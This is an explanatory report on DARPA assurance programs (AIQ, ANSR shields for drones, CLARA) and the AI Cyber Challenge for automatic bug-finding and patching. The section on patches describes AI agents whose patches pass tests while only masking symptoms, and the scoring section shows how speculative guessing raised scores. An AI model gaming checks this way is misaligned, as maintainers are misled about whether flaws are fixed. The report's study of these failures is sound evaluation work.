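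*MAGNET*, a workshop paper from late 2025, calls the toolkit an early-stage vision and a prototype. By August 2026, Kitware was describing it in *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* as an open-source system for evaluating guarantees on frontier models. Neither the paper's abstract nor Kitware's two announcements list any theories confirmed or refuted using MAGNET.

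### Broken assumptions and loose bounds

A guarantee about a model depends on an assumption about its inputs, which can fail in the field. Users ask about new subjects, the world changes, and an enemy may look for inputs the assumption leaves out. A bridge's operator can post a weight limit and weigh the trucks, but a language model's operator would need some way to tell whether current questions still resemble the ones the guarantee covers. That requires knowing *s* in the earlier formula, which no benchmark can measure without data from actual use.

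A bound can also be true but too loose to help. For a fixed model and *n* random test questions, a standard formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that true accuracy is no further below the test score than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

For 100 questions this is about 12 percentage points, whatever the size of the model. But a theory that predicts performance from the training data can't treat the model as fixed, because training chose the model to fit those data. The simplest solution is a bound that holds for every model that training could have produced. If there are *N* of them, the formula becomes

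√(ln(20*N*) / 2*n*).

A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If someone fine-tunes it on 100,000 independent examples, the formula allows true accuracy to be 62,300 percentage points below accuracy on those examples. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the bound is useless. Reducing the allowed gap to 5 points would take more than 15 trillion examples.

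Lipschitz bounds have a similar weakness. If each of a network's 32 layers can at most double a small change in the input, multiplying these limits gives a factor of about 4.3 billion for the whole network. The real effect may be far smaller, but the proof must cover the worst case.

Researchers can get tighter bounds by measuring how simple the trained model is, instead of counting every possible model, or by limiting the task. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which is not known to be an AIQ paper, takes the second approach. Its bound depends partly on a function's *degree*, roughly how many parts of the input the model must combine at once. The paper suggests that transformers generalize least reliably on decisions that require many conditions to hold at once, unless they work through intermediate steps. That could matter for a safety rule with ten conditions.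 But the approach is most promising for functions that researchers already know how to build into a transformer by hand, and these don't include most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

AIQ addresses both problems by combining theory with testing. The organizers of a July 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), several of whom work on AIQ, describe this approach in ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*. They want theories that predict how performance will change when models grow, inputs shift or tasks combine. Researchers would test those predictions on benchmarks and use the failures to improve the theories. These theories would account for changes in the input distribution, whereas older theorems assume it stays the same. The 5% target addresses loose bounds, because a guarantee that accuracy will be between 0% and 100% can't meet it.

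This is a sensible research plan, but it offers less than a full guarantee. If tests are the reason to believe that a theorem's assumptions hold in practice, the buyer is again relying on tests, which may miss the conditions that matter.

The program manager, Patrick Shafto, is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University. He describes the starting point in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of his keynote at the workshop, writing that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promises to take stock of the program after one year, but the abstract gives no results. Kitware's account of the talk mentions work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This should catch mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't show that a theorem's assumptions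 are true of the questions a model will get.

Public results are still limited. The AIQ papers described here include a careful measurement of inconsistency, a theorem about auditing and more efficient ways to run benchmarks. None of them proves that a large language model will reach a stated accuracy in real use, and neither Shafto's abstract nor Kitware's account reports how any theory performed against the 5% target. DARPA told bidders to assume a start in January 2025 and two 18-month phases. On that schedule, the first phase's evaluation was due around July 2026, and the program would end in January 2028.

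## Building systems that can be checked: ANSR and simulated missions

AIQ looks for guarantees about existing models. ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), which DARPA announced in June 2022, tries to make guarantees easier to obtain by changing how engineers build the system. Each system combines neural networks with explicit rules, maps or plans that a person can read and a computer can check.

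### Two kinds of AI with opposite weaknesses

Neural networks handle messy input such as camera images well but are hard to verify. *Symbolic* systems work from written facts and rules. Engineers can inspect a rule, reuse it and sometimes prove what follows from it, but these systems do poorly with raw sensor data, and their rules never cover everything. The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), gives the example of Cyc, a knowledge base that has tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real tasks.

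DARPA hypothesizes that a system combining neural networks with explicit rules can have the strengths of both. For example, a network might report a car ten meters above a street, and the system could use a rule about where cars can be to reject that result. DARPA also wanted the two parts to shape each other during training. In one possible scheme, the computer alternates between fitting a network to the data and searching for rules or equations that reproduce the same data. Engineers could then check those rules against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do.

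An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, showed why checking a finished network isn't enough. It produced tools that search for unsafe behavior, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and recovery routines that take over when a learned component fails. It also produced a framework for *assurance cases*, structured arguments that connect a safety claim to its evidence. These tools helped engineers find defects faster, but engineers could repair a network only by retraining it, which might not work. A vehicle with an unreliable network could stay safe by repeatedly switching to its recovery routine, but it might never finish its mission.

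DARPA defines a system as trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust, both to adversarial changes and to changes that are natural in its field of use.
- An assurance framework supports it, combining different kinds of evidence to assess safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to "some specification and models of 'fitness.'"

The last condition makes trustworthiness relative. A drone could follow its specification perfectly and still do harm that the specification's writers hadn't thought of.

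### The mission, the targets and the teams

ANSR's test case is a drone that surveys a crowded city without human help. A soldier marks an area, and the drone has to find people and vehicles there, work out which are hostile, and keep an up-to-date map of them, which the military calls a common operating picture. The planned drone would also carry an "effects" payload, a term that can include weapons, and a human would supervise its use.

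DARPA divided the work into four technical areas: algorithms, assurance, a platform for demonstrations, and evaluation. The assurance teams are supposed to identify the conditions under which they can show that a system meets its specification, and estimate the risk everywhere else. The evaluators act as a red team and try to disprove those claims.

| Phase | Length | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
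| 1 | 18 months | Test flying, perception and map-building separately in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | Combine them into a complete mission |
| 3 | 15 months | Fly the mission in live exercises at military sites |

DARPA told bidders to assume a January 2023 start, which would end the program in January 2027. When evaluators change a scene, such as by altering the types of vehicles or how they move, performance should drop by less than 5%. DARPA also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing methods. It expected ordinary machine learning to recognize objects with about 60% accuracy, so accuracy itself can't improve tenfold. If the target means a tenth as many errors, accuracy would have to reach 96%.

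DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the winning teams. SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace work on both algorithms and assurance. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the University of Central Florida, Monash University and Carnegie Mellon University work on algorithms. Systems & Technology Research (STR) supplies the demonstration platform. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also tested detectors for TrojAI, runs the evaluations.

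SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes a $5.4 million project that combines large pre-trained models with logic programming. UCLA's work includes *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), which is about training models that generate output piece by piece so that the output respects logical constraints. Monash and Vanderbilt built complete drone-search systems.

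Berkeley represents tasks as *automata*, diagrams of a task's steps and the events that lead from one to the next. An automaton can express an instruction such as "find the red car, then return, and never enter the zone". *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which credits both Assured Autonomy and ANSR, gives such tasks to a learning agent.

According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), Pentagon budget documents list $9.6 million for ANSR in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. Forecast International attributes the 2026 drop to a budget reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing its end.

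### How a shield works

A *shield* sits between a learned policy, which chooses actions, and the vehicle's controls. It blocks or discourages actions that would break a rule. The technique shows how neural and symbolic parts can work together, though it is not specific to ANSR.

The rules can allow for uncertainty. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes a rule for keeping a drone within its operator's sight. Over land, the drone must stay within 50 meters of the operator in fog and 100 meters in clear weather. If there is a 10% chance of fog, a position 80 meters away satisfies the rule with 90% probability.

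*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to a policy's choices. Suppose a drone can move one square north, east or west, and must not enter a keep-out zone marked on its map. Someone is jamming GPS, so a neural network estimates the drone's position from camera images. The shield then works in four steps:

1. The network gives the probability that each neighboring square is in the zone.
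2. A written rule defines a move as safe if the square it leads to is outside the zone.
3. A logic program combines the network's probabilities with the rule to get *P*(safe | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* is safe in situation *s*.
4. The shield multiplies the policy's original probability for each action, *π*(*a* | *s*), by that chance, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The new probability is therefore

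*π*⁺(*a* | *s*) = *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) *π*(*a* | *s*) / *P*(safe | *s*),

where *P*(safe | *s*) is the chance that the original policy would have made a safe move.

The drone's target is to the north, so the policy prefers that direction. The network correctly recognizes that the zone is probably there too.

| Move | Policy's probability | Chance the move is safe | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
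| North | 70% | 10% | 21.2% |
| East | 20% | 80% | 48.5% |
| West | 10% | 100% | 30.3% |

The shield cuts the chance of entering the zone from 67% to about 29%, which is still far too high for a zone the drone must never enter. A stricter shield could forbid any move with less than a 95% chance of being safe, which would leave only west. If no move passed, the drone would have to hover or land, and too many such stops would repeat the problem Assured Autonomy had with its recovery routines. One remedy is to train the policy with the shield in place. The shield's calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy through it.

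### Where the guarantee ends

Suppose the network estimates the drone's position wrongly and gives the northern square only a 1% chance of being in the zone, when it is inside. The shield then calculates that moving north is 99% safe and raises the probability of that move from 70% to 73%. The stricter shield does worse because it forbids moving east, which is only 80% safe. If it keeps the remaining moves in the same proportions, the drone goes north 87.5% of the time.

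The logic is valid in both cases, but it starts from a false fact. An engineer can prove only that the drone stays out if the perception and the rule are both right. The chance of a violation is then no greater than the chance of a perception error that matters. If the network makes such an error on 1% of approaches to the zone, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 50 approaches is about 40%.

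The rule can also be wrong. This one considers only the next square, so it would let a fast drone fly to the edge of the zone with no room to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that a logic program can look several steps ahead if it includes a description of what happens next, but that an exact description may be cumbersome to write.

A drone-landing system from outside ANSR shows how false facts can arise. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to label surfaces and written rules to pick a safe landing site. It succeeded in 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, compared with 57 for the best of four other methods, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the system's failures came from perception. In one scene, the network labeled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paving, and the rules had no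 way to correct the errors.

The rules did make these failures easier to diagnose, because the system records which facts and rules led to each decision. Applying them took only 20 milliseconds of the roughly one second needed to process each image.

### Searching a simulated neighborhood

STR and Microsoft built ANSR's simulator, HAMERITT. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighborhood, with snow, fog, wind and camera noise. A drone receives camera images along with symbolic information, such as a keep-out zone or the fact that the target car has a garage on its right. It may leave its search area, but crossing a keep-out zone counts as a violation.

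In the first phase, HAMERITT let teams test flying and perception separately. In the flying tests, the simulator gave the drone a target's exact location as soon as the target came into the camera's view. In the perception tests, the simulator supplied a safe route. Testing the two separately is a sensible way to find out which one is failing, but it can't reveal the problem in the example above, where a perception error leads the drone into danger. DARPA left combined tests for the second phase.

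*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested Monash's complete system on HAMERITT. The drone had five minutes to find cars matching short descriptions in an area 500 meters square. Vision models find possible targets. A symbolic *world model* then discards impossible detections, such as cars inside walls, and combines evidence from successive images. An optimizer decides which areas to search and for how long, and a path-finding algorithm steers the drone around obstacles and keep-out zones.

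The baseline combined an existing object detector and route planner, both originally selected for the ANSR program. Cai and colleagues then replaced its parts one at a time. The success score is the average share of targets found. The F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, also penalizes false reports.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Success | F1 during flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% | 11.4 |
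| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.7% | 8.2 |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% | 29.1 |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% | 40.2 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 50.3 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 54.1 |

The full system found about twice as many targets as the baseline. The world model added more than 21 percentage points to the success rate with the NEUSIS planner but almost nothing with the baseline planner, which is some evidence that the components depend on each other. Cai and colleagues explain that their planner's routes show each car from more directions, so the system can build up confidence before reporting the car.

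Some of the system's advantage over the baseline came from ordinary machine learning, though, rather than symbolic reasoning. Training a small classifier to recognize car colors and types raised the F1 score of the system's final reports from 30.7 to 41.3, and the baseline had no such classifier.

Vanderbilt and SRI tested a different planner in the same kind of simulation. *Shrinking POMCP* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides a 400-meter-square map into 20-meter squares, each with a probability of containing a target. Before each decision, the planner simulates 3,000 possible searches. An ordinary planner of this type then moves the drone one square and plans again, so the drone may go back and forth between two distant targets. The new planner instead carries out a series of moves until the drone reaches a promising area.

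On average, 81% of the system's target reports were correct, compared with 57% for a baseline that flew back and forth over the area and used an existing object detector. The two systems differed in perception as well as planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new planner. In a simpler two-dimensional test, the new planner needed fewer decisions than the alternatives to find every target. Counting decisions favors a method that makes several moves per decision, and fewer decisions need not mean a shorter flight.

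These results show good performance but provide little evidence about assurance. Both systems plan around keep-out zones, yet none of the main measures in either paper counts how often the drone entered one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that NEUSIS relies on accurate position data, and it also starts with a correct map of walls and trees. A perception error could therefore make it miss a car, but would rarely make it misjudge where a zone was.

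Berkeley's *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to ANSR's original aim. It gives a provably correct way to turn automata into lists of numbers that a neural network can use, so that an agent can learn the best policy for many tasks. The proof covers how the agent represents its instructions, but not whether it can recognize a red car.

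### From simulation to flight

A failure in simulation is usually worth taking seriously. If a planner enters a prohibited zone even with perfect position data, better weather won't fix the problem. Success is weaker evidence because, like a benchmark score, it applies only to conditions like those in the test. A real city has reflections, radio interference and people behaving in ways that nobody programmed into the simulation.

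Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014), in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, measured the difference between simulated and real performance with a 20-gram flapping-wing drone that had to find a window and fly through it. Its automatically optimized behavior succeeded 88% of the time in simulation. In real flights, it succeeded 54% of the time even after a person had adjusted it, compared with 46% for a controller designed by hand. The adjustment was easier because the behavior was a readable tree of conditions and actions. This supports part of ANSR's case, since engineers can correct explicit structure when a simulation turns out to be wrong.

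The search results described here all come from simulation. ANSR's planned live exercises would test whether its results hold in live conditions. Keno and colleagues intended to make the simulated flight dynamics more realistic before those exercises. Vanderbilt University is also building a small autonomous drone with DARPA's support, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*.

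### Have large models made this unnecessary?

In 2022 DARPA called the trend toward ever larger models unsustainable. Since then, large neural models have overtaken systems with hand-built structure on many tasks, and ANSR's teams rely on them. NEUSIS, for example, uses a language model to write the code that coordinates its vision models. The baseline it was compared with dates from 2024, so a newer general-purpose model might narrow the gap with NEUSIS without any symbolic parts.

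Large models can also follow the kind of rules relevant to ANSR. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked a group of AI agents to plan a drone flight from an airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles, and back. The agents produced a direct route that avoided no-fly zones and stayed within altitude limits.

The usual reply is that good performance doesn't provide assurance. One good route doesn't show that the next will be good, and a model that obeys the rules 99.9% of the time breaks them without warning the rest of the time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng and Ruchkin, 2026) argues that engineers should stop evaluating models in isolation and seek assurance for the whole system, including its physical parts. Zheng also worked on NEUROSYMLAND.

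This reply is right, but it doesn't prove that neural and symbolic parts need deep integration. A short conventional program can check every point of a proposed route against a map and reject any route that crosses a zone, whether the planner is symbolic or a large language model. For fixed zones, this gives most of the guarantee with little effort. A rule such as "stay away from crowds" is harder because it requires recognizing a crowd, which is also a problem for a deeply integrated system. Integration would help most if it made the planner propose fewer bad routes, so that the checker rarely had to stop the mission.

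### CLARA

DARPA's next program, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), would build reasoning into the learning system itself rather than add it on. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, the industry's main method is to attach specialized reasoning components to a large language model, which is a limited way to provide safeguards.

In February 2026, the program manager, Benjamin Grosof, set out the plan for bidders in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, which defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". A system should automatically produce a proof of each answer that a non-logician can follow. Each step in the proof should expand into no more than about ten others at any level of detail.

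CLARA differs from ANSR mainly in its scope. ANSR built toward one drone mission, while CLARA is meant to produce general theory and open-source software for systems made of many AI components, in areas such as logistics, wargaming and medicine. Teams will try out their tools on shared problems at hackathons. The targets also address the complaint that verifiable systems perform worse:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
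|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full | Full |
| Error rate | No higher than the best existing system | The same |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least 2, including 1 learning and 1 reasoning method | At least 3, including 2 learning methods |
| Computing time | Grows polynomially when answering | Also when training |

The last row matters because exact reasoning can become too slow to be practical. A full description of how 600 yes-or-no facts depend on one another needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers (more than 10¹⁸⁰). If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the description needs only 61,440 numbers (60 × 2¹⁰). Grosof expects this kind of structure to keep the calculations manageable. Real problems don't always divide this way, and treating related facts as independent can give wrong answers.

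One of his examples is a targeting system with a built-in rule against striking too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system applied the rule correctly, and an investigator could trace a mistake to the fact that caused it. But a neural network would probably still have to recognize the bus. CLARA's separate target for errors is essential because an answer can be fully verifiable and still be false.

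Each CLARA project can receive up to $2 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The first phase lasts 15 months and the second lasts nine. DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to June 22, 2026 in an amendment to the solicitation, so the first phase should end around September 2027.

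## An open competition on real software: the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used AI to secure other software, whereas the programs described so far tested whether AI systems are themselves secure. Contestants built *cyber reasoning systems*, which find and repair software flaws with no human help. DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to August 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which wanted safer software for health care. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on such programs, although volunteers maintain many of them.

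### From purpose-built programs to real ones

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. In it, automatic systems attacked and defended small programs written for the event. According to Team Atlanta, which later won the AI Cyber Challenge, the computers in the older contest allowed only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to its operating system. Linux has more than 300. The team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes the older contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer. The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs in C and Java, and contestants could use large language models.

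Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from a semifinal in August 2024 to the final. According to Trail of Bits (2025), one of the finalists, each received $2 million to improve its system over the next year. After three unscored practice rounds, the seven systems ran in the final for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed analysis of the contest, reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Each system got one scored run, and nobody could fix or steer it once it was running. TrojAI's leaderboard, by contrast, let teams resubmit about twice a day.

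Each challenge was a copy of a real project, such as curl, which transfers data over networks, or Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The organizers planted flaws in most of the copies. In a *full scan*, a flaw could be anywhere in the code, while in a *delta scan* it was in a set of recent changes, like those a developer might propose in an update.

All seven systems used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a small piece of code that passes each input to one part of the program. The organizers supplied the harnesses and drew the competition's projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's collection of more than 1,000 open-source projects set up for fuzzing. They added new projects to OSS-Fuzz where necessary.

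### How the contest scored a system

A system could submit four kinds of work. The points reflected how much of a developer's time each would save.

| Submission | What it does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Provides an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Fixes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | Judges whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
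| Bundle | Links the proof, patch and report that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A bundle with a wrong link could lose points because the link would send a developer to the wrong place. The other three kinds of submission earned full points if they arrived immediately and half if they arrived at the last minute. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one of the patching systems, notes that the organizers also checked patches by hand after the contest.

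The contest then adjusted for accuracy. If a share *r* of a system's submissions on a challenge were correct, its points on that challenge were multiplied by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

Team Atlanta uses this formula in its account of the final. The formula reproduces the penalties that Zhang and colleagues list, about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. At 90% accuracy, the penalty is 0.01%.

### Scoring one flaw

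One of the planted flaws was a *path traversal* in Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archive files. A path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use, usually through a file path containing "..", which means "go up one folder". A program can remove each ".." before using the path, but if it decodes the path only afterward, it will miss "%2e%2e", which is how ".." can appear in a web address. Decoding the path first fixes the flaw.

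Random changes to an input would rarely produce the right encoding in the right place. A language model can read the code, work out what the program does to the path, and write a suitable input.

Suppose a system submits a proof of this flaw a quarter of the way through the time allowed. Halfway through, it submits a patch and correctly confirms another tool's warning about the flaw. If points fall at a steady rate, it earns 1.75 for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 0.75 for the assessment, or 7 in total. If a correct bundle adds 6, the total is 13. If half of the system's submissions on this challenge were wrong, the multiplier would reduce that to 12.2. A wrong bundle would lower the score far more, to 1 before the multiplier if it subtracted 6 points instead of adding them.

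The accuracy penalty was mild enough that some guessing could raise a system's score. Suppose a system has 40 points on a challenge, with nine of ten submissions correct. Just before the deadline, it submits five speculative patches, one of which is correct and earns 3 points. Its accuracy falls to 10 out of 15, but its score rises from 40.0 to 42.5. In a real project, someone would have had to review and reject the four wrong patches.

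### Three ways to build a system

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built several independent systems and ran them together. One of its three flaw-finders, designed for C programs, inserted measuring code into each program to guide the search. This step could fail when the program was built. Another finder did not change the build process and relied more on language models. If one finder failed, the others could continue. The team also used eight different patching agents and accepted the first patch that passed its checks. It chose not to submit patches without a proof of the flaw, although the rules allowed it.

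Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Four agents in turn diagnosed the flaw, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and learned from failed attempts. The company used only models that answer without extended reasoning, and spent $181 per point.

Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, gave its agents more freedom. Its system listed possible flaws, ranked them by a language model's confidence, and tried to prove and patch the most promising ones. If it couldn't prove a flaw within 45 minutes, it could submit a patch anyway, provided its earlier patches had done well enough. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches made this way.

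| Team | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Accuracy penalty | Spending | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 0.1% | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 0.3% | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 7.2% | $31,800 | 210.7 |

Theori had more correct proofs and patches than Trail of Bits and spent less. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second, with 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220. The second-place prize was $1.5 million more than Theori's.

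### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then mostly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely cause is a Wireshark challenge that produced about a terabyte of files when built, enough to fill a system's disks. The central scheduler of another finalist, Lacrosse, failed when it ran out of memory. Team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

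Team Atlanta came close to a similar failure. Its system skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid patching the fuzzing harnesses. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project in a test, which would have made the system skip everything. The team fixed the rule in time, although the projects in the final did not have such names.

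To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran basic tools on each planted flaw under ideal conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 75% of those in C programs but only 17% of those in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. Two general patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, each repaired about half the flaws when given a proof of each flaw. The researchers conclude that a system applying these basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

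About half of the paper's authors were on Team Atlanta, and the rest came from the organizers and two other finalists. The winners might favor an explanation that rewards careful engineering, but the scores over time do show other teams stopping, and the paper also reports that Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project. The exact causes are less certain because teams chose which records to send the organizers.

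Language models helped. The seven systems together found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, where a model could check a short list of changes for the mistake. The systems did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because the models' small errors accumulated.

### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. The contest's administrator later reviewed the count and concluded that only 63 flaws had been planted, which raised the share to 86%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes this correction but doesn't explain why the first count was seven too high. Zhang and colleagues also count 63.

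In the final, the seven systems together patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, but most users would run only one system. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of the improvement came from a rule change. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, while in the final the organizers tested patches against every team's proofs.

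The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers at Ada Logics, a security firm, reproduced 27 issues after the contest. Some of these were not security problems. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count as a security problem. Developers had already fixed some of the other issues.

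The systems did less well at judging other tools' warnings. The best one judged 10 of 13 correctly. Eight of the warnings were valid, so a system that endorsed all 13 would have been right 8 times.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task", without defining a task. A task can't mean a repaired flaw, because the seven teams spent about $355,500 in total, enough for more than 2,300 tasks at that price, which is more than the number of flaws they repaired. The top three teams each spent between about $1,600 and $3,300 per correct patch, including the cost of searching for flaws but not engineers' salaries. DARPA compares its figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty usually pays for the report and not the repair.

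### Patches that pass the tests

A system can test a patch by rebuilding the program, rerunning the proof and running the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check whether patches that passed all three checks fixed the flaw. The experts found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other patching agent did not.

Some of these patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave edges the wrong colors. Another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak.

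The contest systems mostly did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches were wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a language model criticize the patch. Shellphish, another finalist, made no mistakes in 11 patches, but it filtered its patches strictly and may have had easier ones to write.

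This matters outside a contest because the person who receives an automatic patch usually has only the tests to judge it by. Checking the two agents' patches by hand took about a week of work per agent.

### Planted flaws and supplied harnesses

Planted flaws let the organizers measure what the systems missed, which is impossible in ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. The organizers wrote new flaws so that models could not rely on published ones memorized from their training data.

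But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of use. A few of the planted flaws were artificial backdoors labeled with the word "flag", and the repair was to delete them. In delta scans, sets of changes with a planted flaw had at most 1,407 changed lines, while those without one had at least 3,200. A system could in principle have used size alone to decide where to search.

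The supplied harnesses also made the task easier, because a developer who wants to fuzz a new program must first decide which parts an attacker could reach and write code to test them. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but they didn't count toward the score. The organizers released a separate tool for writing harnesses, SHERPA, in the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*.

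The proofs also favored flaws that make a program crash or trigger an automatic warning. A flaw that shows one patient's records to another while the program runs normally would be harder to catch this way, because the system would need information about who is allowed to see them.

The contest therefore showed that automatic systems can find and repair many flaws in large real programs when someone has prepared the programs for testing. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many flaws the systems would miss in an unprepared program. The results are also limited to the models of mid-2025. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

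### Putting the systems to use

Teams that accepted prize money had to release their systems as open source, according to *What's in the SOSS?* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the contest. All seven finalists did so, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for teams that helped put the technology into real software.

More than six months after the code was released, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organizers shut down after the final, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each system was also so tightly integrated that a user couldn't easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patcher.

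Some teams dealt with this themselves. Trail of Bits released a version that runs on a laptop with a small model budget (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Chin and colleagues, from Team Atlanta, built a common framework that runs and combines systems on a user's own machines. They moved the winning system to it and found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. OpenSSF has since accepted the framework as an early-stage project, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

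Woeste reports that in later searches the FuzzingBrain team found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and fixes for eight more on the way. These results are better evidence of practical value than the contest scores, since maintainers had no reason to accept patches for flaws that weren't real. But they don't show how much work the systems saved or how many reports were useless.

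### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger, which the security company VulnCheck has tracked. The table combines VulnCheck's figures, from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck (2026), *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, with the November number of reports from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

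| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

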